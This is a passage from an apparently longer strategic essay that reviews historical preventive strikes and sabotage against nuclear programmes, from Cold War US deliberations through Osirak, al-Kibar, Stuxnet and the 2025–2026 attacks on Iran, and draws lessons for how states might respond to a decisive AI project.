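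The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks preventive war appealed to more than a few hotheads. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* uses official papers from 1949 to 1954 to trace the concern that America's nuclear lead was losing value every year. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, he argues that many scholars have underestimated how strongly the idea of preventive war attracted people during the Cold War. He also argues that the shifting balance affected policy without causing a war. American leaders avoided a showdown in 1950 and 1951, when they felt unprepared, and became more willing to threaten escalation once rearmament had improved their position.

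The most important official answer was the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret strategy review drafted under the lead of Paul Nitze of the State Department. *NSC 68* estimated that by 1954 the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs, enough for a surprise attack that would seriously damage the United States. The review considered war as one of four possible policies and rejected it. It judged that an atomic attack would hurt the Soviet Union badly but probably not make it surrender, and that Soviet armies could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. The review added that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, many of whom would doubt that the war was just.

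They opposed preventive attacks but accepted pre-emptive ones. If a Soviet attack was already on its way, they wanted American forces to strike before it landed, if possible.

Fear of Soviet bombs falling on American cities cannot explain much of this restraint. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours aboard merchant ships. American planners most feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate by invading Western Europe, which American bombs could not prevent.

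American leaders chose to rearm rather than attack the Soviet Union first. Truman signed NSC 68 in September 1950, three months into the Korean War. Military budget requests rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951, according to Teaching American History's edition of the paper, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (1950). The United States could rearm because it was rich and still ahead. A state excluded from a decisive AI project could do the same only if it had the chips and the time to catch up.

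Trachtenberg recounts that in 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a grave threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would betray the country's principles. Eisenhower had wondered in 1953 whether America could afford to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, but he decided against the group's suggestion.

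His planners put the rejection in writing that December, in a draft of basic security policy (National Security Council, 1954). They acknowledged that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. But they judged that neither the United States nor its main allies could accept starting such a war, and wrote that they "must reject the concept of preventive war". By then the Soviet Union could devastate America's allies and seriously damage America itself, and the planners expected it to be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. In a passage still in brackets, they warned that if Soviet leaders believed the United States was bent on war, they might start one at a time of their choosing.

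Several of these reasons apply to AI. An attack might fail to stop the project and still start a war, and exposed allies could suffer most of the retaliation. Moral objections might also restrain a democracy left out of the project, though they would matter less in a state whose rulers don't need public consent.

The planners' confidence in deterrence is harder to apply to a decisive AI project. They could accept a stronger Soviet Union because they expected the United States to keep its ability to retaliate, which would lead both sides to avoid a general war. They said deterrence could still fail through a miscalculation, or through a technological breakthrough that led Soviet leaders to think they could destroy the United States without effective retaliation. A guardian able to disarm a nuclear power would be such a breakthrough.

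### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first but began withdrawing its aid in 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account of the American response to the programme, based on newly declassified documents. The documents show contingency plans for bombing and serious study of commando raids, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had dismissed discussions of an attack as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

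In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". The administration had not yet analysed in any depth what China could do with a bomb. In April the Joint Chiefs answered a request from Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, with a list of ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. These ranged from sabotage by Nationalist agents and a naval blockade to air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

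General Curtis LeMay, who forwarded the list, advised that overt force was unrealistic. He noted that China might not comply even if it signed under pressure, and he expected retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone. The Joint Chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said a nuclear China would become "more restrained", because those who lacked such weapons shouted the loudest. He was also still trying to limit a split in the communist world, and news that he had conspired with Washington against a fellow communist state would have been very damaging.

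The Americans then turned to Taiwan. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, proposed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown as far as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing by Cuban exiles in 1961. The two governments agreed to set up a group to study the idea.

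Destroying the fuel plant at Baotou in 1964 would still have left China with the material for a bomb. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had, and mistook the plant for a plutonium reactor. China was instead relying on enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which American officials thought had room for fewer than half the compressor stages it needed. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

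The analysts also misjudged the date. In August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October CIA scientists revised the estimate to some time in the next six to eight months, and China exploded its bomb the following day. A government that waited until the last safe moment to attack an AI project could similarly misjudge both which part of the project mattered and how close it was to completion.

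The Joint Chiefs finished a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons in December 1963. It needed so many sorties that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, completed a study of the options. He saw real advantages in destroying the programme, above all that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs. But he thought an attack might miss undiscovered sites and would only delay the programme, perhaps by four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

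That estimate concerned a dispersed programme run by a determined government, whereas Israel's later strikes on Iraq and Syria each targeted a single reactor. A delay of four or five years might also be worth more in an AI race than it was to the United States in 1964, if the attacker were close behind and could use the time to overtake its rival.

Johnson's main argument was that the danger did not justify the risk. In a study finished the previous October, he had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, since American forces could reach China without China being able to reach America. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". He thought China wanted the bomb mainly as a deterrent, and the National Security Archive,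 which publishes declassified documents, notes that he credited the bomb with "direct military value" for that purpose. In the formula used above to compare sabotage with a strike, Johnson was putting *d*, the chance that the finished project would lead to subjugation, so close to zero that no attack would be worth any serious risk of war.

George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disputed his reasoning after the test, arguing that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, so even a small Chinese force mattered. Bundy also thought the State Department was playing down the political consequences.

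On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if war with China broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow once more. Ten days later Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States.

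The title of the Diplomat article overstates the influence of Robert Johnson's work. Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president read Robert Johnson's study of military options, though a short summary reached him. They give weight to the Soviet refusals and to the president's determination to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. The president was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace.

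They believe that restraint was wise and that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. Kennedy had feared that a nuclear China would attack its neighbours, but it did not. Another worry, that India and Japan would build bombs of their own, proved partly right. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Japan never did. Some American officials were still tempted to attack after the first Chinese test. In 1965 Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, joined in proposing that the United States sink China's first missile-carrying submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

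The practical objections to attacking China were poor intelligence, a determined builder and the prospect of only a temporary delay, and they would apply to many AI projects. But the most important judgement in 1964 was that the United States would remain far stronger than China after the test. An excluded state could not expect to remain far stronger than a coalition with a working guardian.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

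Five years after refusing to discuss an attack with the Americans, Soviet officials raised the idea themselves. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and fighting broke out again in August. That month an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow was sounding out its communist allies as well. (When Helms himself had raised action against those sites in 1964, White House staff had told him to keep his mouth shut.)

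The Soviet Union had far better means of attack than the Nationalists' commandos. It had missiles and bombers within easy range and a growing army on the border, and its engineers had helped to plan parts of the Chinese programme. But China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and now had a few nuclear weapons it could deliver to Soviet territory. Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying all of them, and China's huge army could have kept a war going for years.

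The Nixon administration did not encourage the Soviets. President Nixon told his advisers that it was against American interests for the Soviet Union to crush China, and in September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. Burr and Richelson cite the journalist Patrick Tyler, who argues instead that Nixon seriously considered giving tacit support to a Soviet strike.

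Moscow never explained why it did not attack, and it may never have intended to. Burr and Richelson leave the question open. Moscow may have made the threat to frighten China into negotiating, and if so, it worked. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened the next month. China kept its nuclear weapons, and Nixon visited Beijing within three years.

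The Soviet case differs from the American ones because China could already hit back. Robert Johnson had thought a few Chinese bombs would be too weak to alter the balance with the United States, but they were enough to make a Soviet attack very risky. An AI project in a nuclear-armed country would have that protection from the start.

The attitude of other powers also mattered. The United States wanted the Soviet Union as a partner against the Chinese program in 1963 and 1964 but could not get its help, and in 1969 the Soviet Union had to consider that an attack might push China and the United States together. A state considering an attack on a guardian project would have less reason to fear pushing its rivals together if the only other great power was already the target.

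## The air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

The United States and the Soviet Union could have bombed China's nuclear plants but didn't. Israel did bomb reactors, at Osirak in Iraq in June 1981 and at al-Kibar in Syria in September 2007. It lost no aircraft in either raid, and neither Iraq nor Syria struck back at the time. Supporters of preventive attacks have long cited Osirak as their best example, though scholars still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's nuclear program at all.

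### Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that France refused and instead sold Iraq a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, still announced the purchase as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

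Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make varied widely. The Israelis put it at 8 kg a year, the French at about 4, and the Iraqis at 2. The CIA, writing two years after the raid, put it at 1. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed less than a year to make enough for one by Israel's estimate and five years by the CIA's.

All these figures assume that Iraq could cheat unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit as often as every two weeks. Making plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied. Critics, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, replied that Iraq could cheat between visits or find excuses to keep inspectors out,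 as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter thinks the French would have noticed anyway.

Israel tried most of the milder options first. It asked France and the United States to stop the project, without success. In April 1979 its agents bombed the reactor's cores while they awaited shipment in France, but only damaged them. Israel may also have killed three engineers who worked for the programme. According to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israel also proposed joint strikes to Iran in 1977. Iran was reluctant until Iraq invaded it in September 1980, and Iranian jets raided the site within days. But according to Fields (2025), in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, the CIA judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings".

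By October 1980 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was telling Prime Minister Menachem Begin that sabotage could not stop the programme. The cabinet was split over an air strike, mostly because of the political consequences. Some ministers feared it would wreck the new peace with Egypt. The chief of military intelligence thought Iraq was five to ten years from having the material for a bomb, but Begin preferred a worst-case estimate of one to two years. He said after the raid that waiting would have led to "another Holocaust", so in the earlier formula he put *d*, the chance of disaster if the project went ahead, close to 1.

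The government gave a further reason for haste. It said the reactor might start up within a month, and as the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains, Israel argued that bombing a working reactor could cause a meltdown. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed the danger to Baghdad. (Begin also faced an election in three weeks.)

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack, and the head of the IAEA called it an attack on his agency's safeguards. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate at the time. Fuhrmann reports that Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested. Iraq fired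 missiles at Dimona in 1991, during the Gulf War, but they missed.

### Al-Kibar

Syria built its reactor in secret, in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. It was a gas-graphite reactor, the type France had refused to sell Iraq, and no inspector had ever seen it. Israeli intelligence reportedly learned what it was from photographs on a Syrian official's laptop.

This time Israel had months rather than years. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush later wrote that the air force could have done so easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". He also thought the intelligence did not prove that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Some American officials wanted to expose Syria publicly instead, and Israel feared the story would leak before it could act.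 Michael Hayden, the CIA director, worried about a war, but Meir Dagan, his counterpart at Mossad, expected the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, to do nothing as long as nobody embarrassed him.

Israel bombed Syria's unfinished reactor on 6 September 2007. Olmert sent word through the Turkish prime minister that he would not draw attention to the raid if Assad did not. Assad claimed that the Israelis had hit an empty military building, and his government bulldozed the site. Few foreign leaders complained, and Israel did not admit the attack until 2018.

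Dagan was right, and secrecy on both sides probably helped. Syria could not protest loudly without explaining what it had been building. A coalition that had publicly announced a guardian would find it much harder to ignore an attack, because its citizens and allies would know what it had lost.

### Whether bombing slowed Iraq down

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the United States and its allies drove it out of Kuwait in 1991, and inspectors then dismantled its programme. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best available, credits Israel for this. He argues that without Osirak, Iraq had to give up plutonium and learn to enrich uranium, which proved too difficult to finish in time. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that the delay was just long enough to prevent Saddam from ever getting a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put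 the delay at up to 15 years.

The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources. She found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Her sources suggest that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a better reactor. Fields quotes her description of Iraq's earlier efforts towards a bomb as "both directionless and disorganized".

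Saddam gave the work a direction within months. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter gives these figures for the programme:

| | Before the raid | After the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Budget | $400 million | $10 billion |

The numbers are suspiciously round, and they can't show how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq was fighting an eight-year war with Iran, which might have made Saddam want a bomb anyway. The Iraqi witnesses also disagree about when the weapons programme began. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, but his source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, whom a former inspector who had co-written with him accused of exaggerating his experiences. Another Iraqi scientist,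 Imad Khadduri, dates the programme to after the attack, as Braut-Hegghammer does.

The new programme was harder to monitor. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise their sites and spread them out. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

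Richard Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), finds no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme and thinks it may have sped it up. Reiter agrees, and argues that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not worked out how to design one. The critics make the stronger case about the programme's size and secrecy, but their claims about timing are less certain, because nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor and a staff trained on it. Without the raid, he might have waited longer before seriously pursuing a bomb, but started from a better position.

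If Israel's strike did delay Iraq's program, the delay mattered because Saddam later invaded Kuwait, which nobody in 1981 could have planned on. Fields thinks that without the invasion, Iraq could very possibly have had a bomb by the mid-to-late 1990s.

If the attack on Osirak backfired, it was mainly because Iraq had been working at less than full effort. A coalition close to superintelligence would probably already be spending all it usefully could, and it could hardly multiply its staff by 17, as Iraq did. An attack might still push the project into secrecy, and it might convince members who had doubts about the guardian that they needed one.

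### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria never replaced its reactor. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why Iraq and Syria reacted so differently. A state that has barely begun its nuclear programme may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find another foreign supplier. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel has much less to replace, and its officials have careers invested in the programme, so bombing it may make it speed up its work. Braut-Hegghammer expects mixed results for states between these two stages. She presents this explanation as a plausible hypothesis because there are too few cases to test it properly.

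Syria belongs at the early end. It had relied on North Korea for the reactor, and once the world knew of the arrangement, neither country could easily repeat it. Syria made no known attempt to rebuild in the three and a half years between the bombing and the start of its civil war in 2011. Assad then lost control of the area around al-Kibar, and the war makes it impossible to say how long the effect of the bombing would have lasted by itself.

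Israel's raid destroyed the al-Kibar reactor building in one night, but the reactor's probable fuel remained nearby for 19 years. In 2026, more than a year after rebels overthrew Assad, the IAEA reported finding 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal in the same province, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). Reactors of al-Kibar's type run on this material. Israel had threatened to bomb the storage site before Washington brokered a deal for the IAEA to remove the material, according to Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site* (2026). In September, however, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported that the uranium would stay in Syria under IAEA safeguards.

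### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

Two raids by one country are weak evidence of what other states would do. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Attacks were rare, and most came during wars already under way. Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's atomic research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in the 1990s. In a later study that extends to 2007, and so includes al-Kibar, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted a total of 16 attacks.

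Fuhrmann also names six governments that seriously considered such an attack but held back: Egypt, India, Pakistan, South Korea, the Soviet Union and the United States. The United States considered attacking both China and North Korea. India came closest in the 1980s, when Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant that her government called off at the last minute. The true list is probably longer, because governments don't publicize the attacks they decide against.

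Three conditions made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government there, and opposed foreign policies. The effect of past conflict was nearly three times its standard error, and another team reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate in 2020. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic, though Britain, France and India all built bombs as democracies. An autocracy left out of an AI project might likewise distrust a coalition of democracies running it, but the data contain no attack by an autocracy on a democracy.

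Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2009 working paper also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. But Indian officials said they feared condemnation, as did Bush in 2007. There have been so few attacks that a statistical analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. The finding also applies only to targets without nuclear weapons.

The later study found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime strikes caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a weapon, when an attacker's legal case is weakest. A state that waits for proof of danger may get more sympathy, but its attack may then come too late to work.

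### What made the two reactors attackable

Iraq and Syria each had one facility that mattered. Osirak stood in plain view outside Baghdad. Syria hid its reactor but could not move it once Israel found it. Iraq, North Korea and Iran learned from the 1981 strike on Osirak, and all three scattered and concealed their later sites. A coalition building a guardian could learn from the same examples.

Iraq and Syria were also weak. Neither had nuclear weapons, Iraq was already at war, and Syria had repeatedly lost to Israel. Israel could therefore accept the risk of retaliation without putting its survival at stake. An excluded state, by contrast, would usually be attacking a richer and better-armed opponent.

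Israel treated the start-up date as a deadline, attacking both reactors before they were running and probably years before they could have led to a bomb. It acted when the targets were about to become harder to attack, well before they became dangerous. If excluded states reason in the same way, the critical moment for a guardian might come earlier than the last weeks before completion, perhaps when the coalition is about to move the work underground or spread copies of the software across several countries. Outsiders can tell roughly when a reactor under construction will be ready, but they have no such date for an AI project, which might lead a nervous government to attack early.

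## Sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme depends on centrifuges, not on a single reactor that its enemies could destroy before it started up. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Thousands of them fit in one underground hall, and Iran can build more. From about 2006, the United States and Israel secretly tried to slow the programme. They bombed it in June 2025 and went to war with Iran eight months later. As of December 2026, the war still has no settlement.

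Much of the argument over whether these attacks worked depends on how little enrichment remains once uranium reaches 60% purity. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. Leaving aside losses along the way, a country must remove about 988 atoms to reach 60% and about 992 to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. A country with uranium at 60% has therefore done nearly all the enrichment needed for a weapon, so a stock small enough to move by road can matter more than the factory that made it.

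### Stuxnet

Most experts think the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a computer worm, though neither government has admitted it. The worm infected the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators saw normal readings. The staff could not tell whether to blame bad parts, their own mistakes or an enemy. Security companies found the worm in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant. In *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that people had long predicted, and shown in controlled tests, that code could do physical damage, but Stuxnet did it "in the wild".

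The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The centrifuges broke down often, so ordinary faults may explain some of the losses. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials believed the Stuxnet worm had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher in London, argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attack, and that discovering the worm had taught Iran to protect itself better.

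These estimates conflict less than they seem to. More than half the centrifuges at Natanz were not yet enriching uranium in late 2009, so the plant could lose a tenth of its machines and still raise its output. The length of the delay depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack, which nobody outside Iran knows.

Scholars also disagree about who gains from cyber weapons. Many writers in 2010 believed that the internet helped weak states against strong ones, that attack was becoming easier than defence, and that attackers could stay anonymous and so ignore threats of retaliation. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet contradicted all three beliefs. Two powerful states had attacked a weaker one, the weapon was hard to build, and it appealed to the attackers because they wanted to avoid an open war. He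 concluded that cyber attacks add only marginally to the power of strong states. Lucas Kello, who thinks that cyber weapons have changed international politics much more deeply, debated this with him in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Kello's main point, which Stuxnet supports, is that such weapons let states do serious harm without going to war.

If Lindsay is right, a small state left out of an AI project could not count on sabotaging it from a distance. The makers of Stuxnet needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of machines that Iran seldom changed. An AI laboratory replaces its software constantly and its chips every few years, which would make similar preparation harder.

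According to the same New York Times reporting, American officials brought Israel into the Stuxnet operation partly to persuade it not to bomb Iran. In that respect Stuxnet worked, since Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear plants for another fifteen years.

### Killings, explosions and a tunnel in a mountain

Stuxnet was part of a larger effort. Chris Morton, in a chapter of the book *A Fierce Domain*, calls it the centrepiece of a covert American campaign code-named Olympic Games, which he connects with two spying programs, Duqu and Flame. In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay placed Stuxnet within two decades of secret campaigns and thought it a mistake to study the worm as a separate act of war.

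Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth. Iran blamed Israel. The killings then stopped for some years. In 2015 Iran accepted an agreement with six world powers that restricted its nuclear programme far more than the Stuxnet worm had. Under the agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors in. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019.

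Sabotage then resumed, and Iran's answers are easy to trace:

| Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| Explosion at a centrifuge workshop in Natanz, July 2020 | Announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, former head of its weapons work, November 2020 | Passed a law requiring 20% enrichment and fewer inspections |
| Explosion and power cut at Natanz, April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% within a week |
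| Attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, June 2021 | Moved the work, some of it underground |

The order of events does not prove that each attack caused the response that followed it. Iran wanted relief from American sanctions, and raising enrichment was a way to press for it. But the attacks gave a good argument to Iranian officials who wanted to go further, and inspectors never regained the access they lost. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so they cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has.

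The programme grew steadily after that. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found that Iran could make more weapons-grade uranium than three months earlier, because it had more enriched uranium and more advanced centrifuges.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 9 June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned about the growing stockpile and the questions Iran had not answered, as UN News reported in *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks* (2025). Three days later the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

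Israeli leaders said they had to act before Iran built a bomb. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The attack was preventive by this report's definitions. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June.

Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz plant, cut power to the underground halls, bombed the uranium works at Isfahan, and killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. It had no bomb that could reach Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, but the United States did. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen of their largest penetrating bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Hacking was by then used to support bombing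 instead of replacing it. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, notes that Washington has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in the operation.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also struck an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and nobody died there. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

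Trump immediately said that the sites were "obliterated". The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months in a preliminary report that was leaked within days. The director of the CIA responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. The Pentagon then settled on an estimate of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

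The officials were partly measuring different things. Rebuilding the plants as they were would take years, but making enough material for one bomb might take much less time if Iran still had its uranium enriched to 60% and could set up a modest number of centrifuges at a hidden site. Satellite photographs can show damage to a building but not whether anyone moved the uranium out first.

### The missing uranium

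The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. The 60% uranium could make as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to NDTV's *UN Watchdog Unable To Verify Iran's Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stock In Months*. Iran kept this uranium in containers about the size of a scuba tank.

Before the attack, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) explains that the IAEA's guidelines require it to check such material every month. But the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi told the board of the IAEA (2025) in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out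 of the bombed ones.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps towards full inspections. Iran took none of them, and formally ended the agreement about ten weeks later, on 20 November, after the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the whole situation. In February 2026 Iran also wrote that, with more attacks threatened, normal inspections were inconsistent with its "essential security considerations".

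That reason may be an excuse, but it has some merit, because Israel could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose its targets. A coalition whose AI project had already been attacked might refuse foreign inspectors for the same reason, even if inspection was the best way to calm its rivals.

### The war that began in February 2026

By early 2026 the inspectors were relying mostly on satellite photographs. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not establish its purpose, PBS reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended uranium enrichment*. After months of saying the programme had been obliterated, Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted it.

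Talks in Geneva on 26 February ended without a deal. Iran still refused to stop enriching uranium or hand over its stockpile, but the two sides planned technical talks in Vienna the next week, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. They killed Khamenei on the first day and struck hundreds of targets, most of which had nothing to do with uranium. Officials gave several aims, including regime change, and called the war pre-emptive, as the Bush administration had called the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

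Nuclear sites were a small part of the bombing. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz in early March, and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab later that month. One attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. The IAEA (2026) detected no rise in radiation in the region in the first days of the bombing. In June, Grossi told the board of the IAEA (2026) that a drone with a large explosive charge had knocked out electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates in May. The station had to turn to diesel generators.

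Iran's retaliation was much heavier than in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. It also hit commercial data centres, as Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* describes, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Fuel prices rose worldwide. Several ceasefires and a memorandum signed in June failed to end the conflict. By November the American military had spent about $48 billion on it.

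A country without nuclear weapons, already badly damaged by one bombing campaign, was therefore able to hurt the whole world economy. Planners who had seen its restrained response in June 2025 could easily have underestimated the risk of a wider war. Iran had more reason to hold back in 2025, when its government was not fighting for survival.

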